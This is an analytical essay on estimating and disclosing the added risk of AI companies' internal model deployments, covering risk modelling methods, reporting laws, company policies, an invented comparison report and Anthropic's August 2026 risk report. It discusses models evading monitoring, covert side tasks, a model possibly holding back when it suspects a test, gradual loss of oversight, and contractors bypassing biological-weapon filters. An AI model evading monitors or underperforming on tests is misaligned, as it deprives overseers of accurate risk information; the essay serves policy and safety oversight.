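Tests provide some of the inputs, but analysts have to get the rest in other ways, such as expert elicitation, in which specialists estimate a quantity, discuss their reasons and then estimate it again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used this method to connect a model's performance on hacking exercises with a criminal group's chance of developing and deploying malware. The experts thought the models of the time might raise that chance by 5–10%.

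SaferAI, the research organisation where Murray works, has since extended this approach to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes asking experts, for example, how likely a criminal group using a model is to complete a certain step if a certain task is the hardest that the model can solve. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. One scenario needed 50 such estimates from each expert, and a full scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

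A company could in principle look up the answers for its internal model's score and the best public model's score, and subtract the second from the first. But this only works if the two models score differently on the test. One of SaferAI's two tests was Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues report that the leading models were solving about 93% of it by mid-2026.

A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram in which each point represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. When an attacker has to complete every step, the probabilities multiply. When either of two methods will do, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

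1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

For example, an attacker might enter a computer system by deceiving an employee (a 20% chance of success) or by exploiting a software flaw (30%). The chance of getting in is then 44%. If two later steps have chances of 50% and 40%, the whole attack has an 8.8% chance. An internal model that doubled the attacker's chance with software flaws to 60% would raise this to 13.6%, an increase of only about half, because the attacker already had another way in. The probability network can also represent a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a single point that affects several steps.

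Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to see how uncertain the result is. A computer repeatedly picks a plausible value for each input and recalculates the answer. This avoids the exaggeration that comes from assuming the worst about every input. If each of five factors could plausibly be three times its best estimate, their product could be 243 times as high, but all five are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a log scale, an equally plausible high value for the product is about 12 times its best estimate.

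When experts have little evidence, an upper bound may reflect what they know better than a best guess. Suppose that employees of AI companies had used dangerous internal models for a total of 20,000 person-years without a known catastrophic attempt. The rule of three puts the upper 95% limit at 3 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5 attempts per 10,000 person-years. That is higher than the highest rate in the insider example, so this record would not rule out any of the rates used there. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed an attempt.

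Lower bounds can support a rule about when to act. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards once a model can take over the simulated network The Last Ones at a rate "distinguishable from zero", meaning that the lower confidence limit on its success rate exceeds zero. They intend this to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards. But under their statistical method, one success puts the lower limit above zero, however many attempts the model makes. Requiring the limit to exceed 5%, for instance, would keep one success from being enough.

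### What the published models found

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. They then compared a scenario where attackers get no significant benefit from AI with one where they have unrestricted access to the best models of late 2025.

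AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, but the fall may not be real. The estimates for both came from a language model, which often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, and this lowered the average. None of the four factors was consistently the most important.

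Human experts provided estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the role of five different cybersecurity specialists. Claude also estimated the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences accumulated, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

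These results can't be used directly as estimates of marginal risk for internal deployment, because the baseline is a world without useful AI and the attackers are outsiders. Murray and colleagues also leave out safeguards, arguing that determined attackers can usually get around them. In the insider example, leaving them out would remove the difference between 1% and 6%. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which an analyst of internal deployment would certainly need.

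Anterola and colleagues distinguish between ways of releasing a model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and set a multiplier of 1 for access through a public API. Open weights can have a higher multiplier, and restricted or internal access a lower one. By their central estimate, a model like Mythos Preview would add less than $1 billion of harm a year only if exposure were about 1.5% of the public level, which implies roughly $67 billion a year with full public access. They conclude that internal-only use is much closer to an acceptable level.

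That conclusion depends heavily on inputs they chose, including the multipliers. The $500 billion figure has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that range alone could move the 1.5% target to anywhere from about 7.5% to 0.75%. The $1 billion limit comes from California's definition of a catastrophe, which applies to a single incident, whereas the risk model adds up a year of mostly smaller crimes. A single multiplier also describes a helpful-only model poorly, because fewer people can use the model but each gets more help from it. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to produce a number.

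Researchers have checked parts of these models, but not their predictions of harm. Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. This shows that he was paying attention and could spot implausible figures, but he was only one reviewer, and plausible figures can still be wrong.

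For risks from the model's own actions, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) reports a stronger check, which combines several inexpensive tests into one score. The score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often models pursued harmful goals while evading monitoring in long simulations. A score like this could help a company judge whether its internal model is more dangerous than a public one. It can't provide a yearly probability, because nobody knows how often the simulated situations would occur in real use or whether models would behave the same way in them.

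### The dispute over false precision

Changing one guess can move the estimate from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 90, so it may not seem worth calculating. A figure such as 1.1 in 1,000 looks like a measurement, and readers may remember it after they have forgotten the caveats. A company could also adjust the attempt rate until the answer looked acceptable. Delaney and colleagues consider false precision worse than acknowledged uncertainty, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

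The calculation may also have the wrong structure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a coding agent deployed inside an AI company. It treats loss of control as a state in which people can no longer check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A company could reach that state gradually, for instance if its engineers reviewed less code each month because the agent was usually right. No one would have made an attempt, and no safeguard would have failed on a particular day, so the five-factor formula would give a risk of zero, however precise its inputs.

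Supporters of numerical estimates reply that a verbal rating depends on the same guesses without showing them. When Anthropic rates a risk "very low", one reader may think of 1 in 90,000 and another of 1 in 900, and they won't discover that they disagree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies, and every policy got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

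Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase cybercrime losses tenfold and losses don't change, the model needs correcting. This argument is good for common crimes but weak for rare catastrophes, because a company whose insiders add a yearly risk of 1.1 in 1,000 will probably see no catastrophe in a decade, and neither will one whose insiders add a hundredth as much. Only some of the inputs can be checked soon enough to be useful, such as how many people have access, how often test subjects succeed, and how many planted attacks the monitors catch.

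On balance, it is better to calculate an estimate than not to, provided the company publishes the inputs and the range along with the result. Many decisions don't depend on the least certain number. In the insider example, giving only 200 people access to the version without safeguards removes 82% of the added risk whether the attempt rate is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000, as long as those 200 are no more likely than their colleagues to make an attempt.

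The company must consider the attempt rate to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it can work backwards from the risk it will tolerate. If its limit is an added yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the original arrangement is acceptable only if each person's yearly chance of making an attempt is below about 1 in 1.1 million. With the restriction to 200 people, that chance can be as high as 1 in 200,000. Security staff and outside reviewers can then debate whether employees are that unlikely to make an attempt, which is a more specific question than whether the risk is "very low".

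## What an internal-use risk report must and should say

Outsiders can check an estimate of added risk only if the company discloses it. California, New York and the European Union now have rules on reporting the risks of internal use, but a company could comply with all of them without comparing its internal model with a public one.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for these frameworks, although a company has to follow the one it publishes.

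Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Cal OES web page that links to the reporting portal. A company could therefore report twice a year if it could defend that schedule as reasonable. The duty covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, but the law largely lets the company decide what an assessment contains.

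Section 22757.13 of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts the summaries from public records requests and requires the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the section doesn't require a similar report on the summaries. The public may never learn what a company's assessment contained unless the company chooses to publish it.

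Incident reports have shorter deadlines. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must say whether the incident involved internal use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues say its text is substantially identical to California's, including the three-month timetable, so a company could probably write one report for both states.

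The EU's code of practice binds only the companies that have signed it, but other developers must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. Three of the code's measures are relevant to internal use. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory tells the EU's AI Office how it has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.2, it justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, and under Measure 7.3, it describes the security measures that protect the model.

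It is disputed whether any of this applies to a model that never leaves the company. The code's glossary counts a developer's own use as "use", and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that signatories must assess. It also requires protection against insiders and against models that copy themselves or commit sabotage. But the AI Act doesn't specify whether its duties on the "use" of a model extend to internal use. The duty is much less certain for a model that the company never intends to sell than for one it both sells and uses internally.

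None of these rules requires a comparison with a public model. The EU code's test for "similarly safe" models involves a comparison, but only as an optional way to reduce a developer's duties. A company can satisfy Measure 7.2 by arguing that the risk is acceptable in absolute terms, and it can send California a summary that doesn't mention another company's model. Charnock and colleagues add that neither California's law nor the code specifies what a company should disclose about internal deployments.

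### What companies have promised

Anthropic makes a more specific promise in its current policy, version 3.4. It will publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when staff start using the model, so a company that tests slowly gets more time. Anthropic also publishes a full risk report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If staff start using a model the day after that date, and it doesn't trigger the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reports may not mention it for about seven months.

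Chemical and biological misuse can trigger an analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model to the public, but not when it only uses one internally. Cyber misuse isn't among the policy's threat categories. Mythos Preview would probably have triggered an analysis anyway, since Anthropic judged that it posed a higher risk from misalignment than earlier models. But a small internal model that specialised in finding software flaws, or in virology, could be much more useful to a malicious employee than any public model without triggering an analysis.

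In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards and gave a partial reason for worrying less about them. It thought the main danger from known biological weapons came from many people having access to unguarded models, and that the few employees capable of stealing one didn't significantly change the risk. That reasoning holds only if unguarded access inside the company is rare, and Anthropic later found that it wasn't.

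OpenAI and Google DeepMind also address internal use in their policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, requires safeguards to be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external", and to misaligned models. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework describes possible safeguards for internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. Both passages are about protecting the company's systems, and neither commits the company to tell the public how an internal model differs from a public one.

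### A procedure for deciding when to report

The guide by Delaney and colleagues fills much of this gap. A company works through three questions.

1. Does the internal system pose a higher risk than anything the company has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been through a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out, such as training to reason in numerical vectors instead of readable text. If not, the company needs to do no more than the law already requires.
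2. Has something invalidated the previous safety case? A rise in any one of means, motive and opportunity is enough, and so is a serious, unforeseen incident. The company then has 14 days to update its report. It rewrites the whole safety case if the change is large, or only the affected part if it is small. A company with no safety case has to write one.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the company sends a routine update, which may repeat most of the previous one.

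Adding a single tool or fixing a bug doesn't bring a system into scope. The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up to a significant one. If a company uses several similar models, it can report on the riskiest and explain why the argument covers the others.

Reports should present the strongest counterarguments to their conclusions and explain why any evidence was left out. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether a company skipped a test because it would have been uninformative or because the company preferred not to run it. Delaney and colleagues cite METR's assessment of GPT-5 as an example of good practice. In it, METR said it had skipped some sabotage tests because the model's abilities as an agent were too limited for the tests to matter.

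The guide also divides the report between two audiences. Evidence about a model's own misbehaviour can go in a public summary, with redactions. Evidence about insiders goes to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because describing access rules and staff vetting could help someone evade them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into their own systems).

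Because the guide files uplift trials and tests of dangerous capabilities under insider threats, this division would put the most direct comparisons between internal and public models in the confidential annex. Most of these results don't need that protection. Anthropic published its virology trial of Mythos Preview without revealing how it monitors its staff. A company could publish how much more its model helps people than a public one does, and share the details of who can use the model and how they are monitored only with the regulator.

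The guide barely covers faster research as a danger in itself. It calls for plenty of evidence about automated research, but as a sign of what a misbehaving model could do. A company could therefore write a complete safety case on misbehaviour and insiders without estimating how much sooner its next model will arrive.

### What to disclose, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues start from a list of facts instead of a safety argument. Their disclosure table has four categories:

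| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones, their scores on tests of AI research, where their abilities diverge, and their share of the company's internal AI use |
| Usage | Which tasks they do, whether they work unsupervised for minutes or days, and how many changes to the training system a human expert reviews |
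| Safety measures | What monitoring exists, how the company has tried to defeat it, and how the models score on tests of misalignment |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, rules for staff, who has access, and planned responses to worrying behaviour |

Such facts are easier to check than an argument, and they let outsiders compare companies. But a company could answer every question truthfully without concluding whether its model is safe. In a safety case, the company does reach a conclusion, but it chooses which facts support it, so the two proposals work better together.

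The rules also differ in timing. The next table applies each rule to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026. It assumes that the company realised that day that the model was significantly riskier than its predecessors, and that version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which came later, was already in force.

| Rule or proposal | First report due | Recipient | Comparison with a public model |
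|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on a three-month schedule | By late May | Cal OES, confidentially | Not required |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | 26 March | The public | Not required |
| Delaney and colleagues | 10 March | The regulator, with a public summary | Recommended |
| Charnock and colleagues | With the update itself | The public in outline, with details for regulators and auditors | Recommended in outline |

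The public learned of the model on 7 April. Under the slowest of these rules, the regulator could have heard about it weeks later.

Charnock and colleagues concede that disclosing a model's origins or how much computing power it uses could reveal a new training run to competitors long before release. They suggest telling regulators and auditors first and publishing later, with shares or rough summaries instead of exact amounts. That seems workable, because comparing a model with a public one requires test scores and permissions but not details of the model's design. The delay has to be short, though. If a company withholds its comparison for two months and its lead over public models lasts six weeks, the difference will be gone before the public reads about it.

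Disclosure could also speed up competition. A company that learns a competitor has moved much of its computing power to internal research may feel it has to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would limit such figures to private reports where necessary. That exception is reasonable for computing power, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the safety comparison.

The security objection is stronger for some details than for others. A precise description of a monitoring system helps anyone who wants to evade it, including a misaligned model. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to consider that their own AI systems may read what they publish. Yet outsiders who see the details can also find flaws. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security found several new vulnerabilities. His findings support showing the details to a few trusted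 testers, which companies can do without publishing them.

Charnock and colleagues have a weaker answer to worries about reputation. They accept that summaries can't fully remove the risk of embarrassment, but reply that identifying bad practices is ultimately in a company's interest. That may be true over several years, but a manager deciding whether to reveal that nobody reviews most changes to the training code is likely to think about the immediate consequences. Companies will probably be least willing to volunteer the worst facts, which is a good reason to make the core of the report compulsory.

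### An example of the comparison

Neither proposal includes a completed comparison, so here is an invented one. A company uses a model called Heron internally. The company's best public model is Wren, and the best open-weight model from any developer is Finch.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions and date | Heron as of 20 February 2027, compared with the models that were public on 1 March 2027. |
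| Baseline for misuse and theft | Finch, retrained to stop refusing. It helps an attacker more than any hosted product does with its filters on. |
| Baseline for Heron's own actions and for research speed | Wren, with the same permissions as Heron. No competitor's public model scored higher on programming or research tasks. |
| Relation between the models | Heron is Wren with further training on long programming tasks. The company doesn't plan to release it. |
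| Safeguards | 900 staff use a version that refuses harmful requests, and 40 testers use a helpful-only version. The company logs all use. |
| Access | Heron can edit training code and start small training runs. It can't read model weights. Until January, the company let Wren edit code but not start training runs. |
| Uplift evidence | No new trial. In November, 20 biologists with a helpful-only Wren made 1.5 fewer critical errors in a protocol than 20 with Finch (95% interval 0.2 to 2.8). Heron scores about the same as Wren on virology, so the company expects similar uplift. |

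The test results follow, with 95% intervals for the differences.

| Test | Heron | Public model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a simulated network, refusals off | 18 of 40 | Finch: 6 of 40 | 30 points (10 to 47) |
| Virology questions, refusals off | 55% | Wren: 56% | −1 point (−5 to 3) |
| Covert side task, same permissions | 6 of 200 | Wren: 4 of 200 | 1 point (−2 to 5) |
| Speed of research, 200 tasks with each model | 1.15 | Wren: 1 | 15% faster (4% to 27%) |

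The company then draws a conclusion for each pathway and explains what could change it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Adds risk, mainly through the 40 testers. If one person in 100,000 makes an attempt each year, and Heron raises the chance of success by 47 points, the added chance of a successful network attack is about 1 in 5,000 a year. |
| Theft | Adds risk. A thief would have the same advantage over users of Finch until public models caught up. |
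| The model's own actions | No clear increase over Wren in the same role, but the test can't rule out that Heron succeeds 5 points more often. The permission to start training runs adds risk with either model. |
| Faster research | Adds about 0.9 months of progress every six months (0.2 to 1.6). Safety work may not speed up as much. |
| Strongest counterargument | Heron's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test in 12% of the covert tasks, and Wren's in 5%. If Heron held back, the real difference is larger than the measured one. |
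| Revision | Within 14 days if Heron gets new permissions, more than 60 people get the helpful-only version, a new version gains over 5 points on any test, or a serious incident occurs. Otherwise within three months. |

Several choices in this entry make the company's case harder to prove. For misuse, the company uses the top of the interval, 47 points, instead of the measured 30, and assumes that monitoring stops nobody. It also reports the effect of the new model separately from the effect of the new permissions. If it had only compared Heron with Wren in the same role, it could have reported "no clear increase" without mentioning that both models can now start training runs.

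The virology result compares Heron with Wren, although the baseline for misuse is Finch. The company uses this result to justify reusing the November trial, which did compare Wren with Finch. If Heron had scored 10 points higher than Wren, the November trial would no longer have been good evidence and the company would have needed a new one.

A company with less evidence could still complete the entry. If it had no research trial, it could report a staff survey and explain why the answers might be too high or too low. If it had never tested Finch, it would have to say so, and readers would know that the misuse conclusion had little support. Comparing risks doesn't show whether they are acceptable, so the full report also needs the absolute risk and the company's reasons for accepting it.

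Most of the report could be public. The regulator might see the exact number of testers, the list of permissions and the share of planted attacks that the monitors caught, while the public version might give the number of testers as "fewer than 50" and describe the permissions in general terms.

### Model 2 in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, is a good test of how far current practice is from this example. The report is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reader's summary.

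The report revealed the existence of Model 2, the kind of model that might never have appeared in a system card. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying that it has no current plans to release Model 2, and that the model is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. Staff nevertheless used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agents and data generation.

Anthropic compared Model 2 mainly with Mythos 5. Model 2 was noticeably better on many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Model 2 was about 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's own capability index, with wide error bars.

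Mythos 5 isn't public, but Fable 5 is, and it has the same weights, so the 1.5 points also approximate Model 2's lead over Anthropic's best public model with the safeguards removed. They don't measure Model 2's lead over what the public could do with Fable 5, or over competitors' models.

The gap was larger on a more specific test, which measured how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz reports scores of 62.8% for Model 2, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 suggests that it may be particularly good at the work that matters most for speeding up research, which an index of general ability would partly hide. But Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below its predecessor, Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained. Either the test is noisy or it measures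 something narrower than general capability, and without an uncertainty interval for the difference, it's hard to know how much of the 12.5-point lead to believe.

The Next Web adds that Model 2 hadn't been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release. That is understandable for a model Anthropic doesn't plan to sell, but staff were already using it heavily, so the tests were already needed to assess internal risk.

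### What the August report concluded

Anthropic rated the absolute risks from misalignment and from automated research as low. It was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed.

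That comparison is with research done without AI. An entry like Heron's would instead compare research using Model 2 with research using Fable 5, and the difference could be anything from negligible to most of the gain. Mowshowitz praises the report for covering both absolute risk and the marginal risk "given everyone else exists", but that marginal risk is again a comparison with the rest of the industry, not between internal and public models.

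As with METR's exercise, the absolute ratings put an upper limit on the marginal risk. If they are right and "low" means little risk, Model 2 added little in these two categories, though exactly how much is unknown. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the report excludes cyberattacks from its main threats, the category where the Heron example shows the clearest increase.

The conclusion for each pathway should give the size of the uplift as well as the result of the threshold test, because a model below the threshold may still help attackers a good deal. For biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but in May 2026 the company changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The change may be justified as a better description of the worst danger. But The Next Web reports Anthropic's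 conclusion that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift without meeting the new threshold, and a reader who saw only the test result would miss that uplift.

### The contractors without filters

The August report also disclosed a failure that a count of users might have exposed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

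Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

Under the guide by Delaney and colleagues, this counts as internal use with reduced safeguards, even where the underlying model was already on sale. It also shows that a company can badly misjudge how many people have access. At the attempt rate in the earlier insider example, 50,000 people would make 0.5 attempts a year, 25 times as many as that example's 2,000 users. The contractors' real rate is unknown, and the classifiers were only one of several possible obstacles, but any plausible estimate of insider risk would have to include a group of that size.

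Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had dangerous as well as legitimate uses.

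Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The search supports this conclusion only to the extent that Sonnet 5 can recognise a careful attacker who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. Staff read 92 of an enormous number of transcripts. Anthropic could have better estimated what the search might miss by planting realistic dangerous conversations in the data and counting how many the model found.

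Because of the gap, Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed at the time of its February report as low instead of very low. That report had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic also wrote that, given the discovery, other unknown problems of this kind are more likely. It deserves some credit for this, since few companies publicly correct their own safety reports. But the gap had been over for about four months when the August report described it. Anthropic's 30-day rule didn't apply, because biological misuse of an internal model doesn't trigger it. The procedure proposed by Delaney and colleagues would have required a new safety case within 14 days for a serious, unforeseen failure of this sort.

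A related incident did involve a model stronger than the public ones. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key, and for about two weeks they could have used it to reach Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. An outside tip revealed this in April. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes and reported that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. A risk report based on Anthropic's official access list would have been wrong for those two weeks, because it would have left out people who had unfiltered access without approval.

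### The month before publication

The August report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the policy allows. Anthropic introduced this gap so it could check a long report thoroughly without adding last-minute changes.

The transcript review that uncovered the three breaches began during those 30 days, on 23 July, according to Rep. Casar's office. The policy lets a report include later information without promising completeness, and Anthropic raised its misalignment rating partly because of such incidents. The rating therefore reflects some events after 15 July, but the list of models stops at that date and omits Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later.

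Thirty days is a long time for marginal risk. Mowshowitz estimates that Model 2's lead of 1.5 points on Anthropic's index equals only about a month of progress, though he suspects the index understates the lead. If he is right about the month, public models could have closed the whole measured gap before anyone outside the company read about it. A company can keep a fixed date for most of its report, but it should check the public baseline again in the week of publication, which takes a few tests and doesn't require rewriting a 186-page report.

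### Who checks the report

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that meets the threshold for automated research and is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one, but had not done so for the August report when it came out. METR later reviewed that report's section on automated research.

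The earlier review of the February report shows what outsiders can contribute. On 8 May, METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one covering the section on automated research as METR first received it and the other accounting for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not criticize how Anthropic presented its evidence, but recommended improving the staff survey. Readers can compare the two versions to see which criticisms Anthropic intended to act on.

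The review also came late for anyone interested in internal use. By 8 May, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for more than two months, so the February report no longer described its strongest model. Version 3.4 asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, which would help. But a reviewer who also had to repeat some of the comparison tests would need access to the model well before that deadline.

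For the August report, Anthropic tried a faster kind of review. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether the section on misalignment misrepresented or omitted anything. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as largely faithful but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. It also criticized Anthropic for redacting an incident that it described as among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but left the incident redacted.

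A model with access to the company's records can check far more of them than an outsider with a 30-day deadline. However, Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, and its review is of little use in the case that matters most, where the model is misaligned and good at hiding it. An outsider could use such a review as a list of places to look, perhaps starting with the redacted incident.
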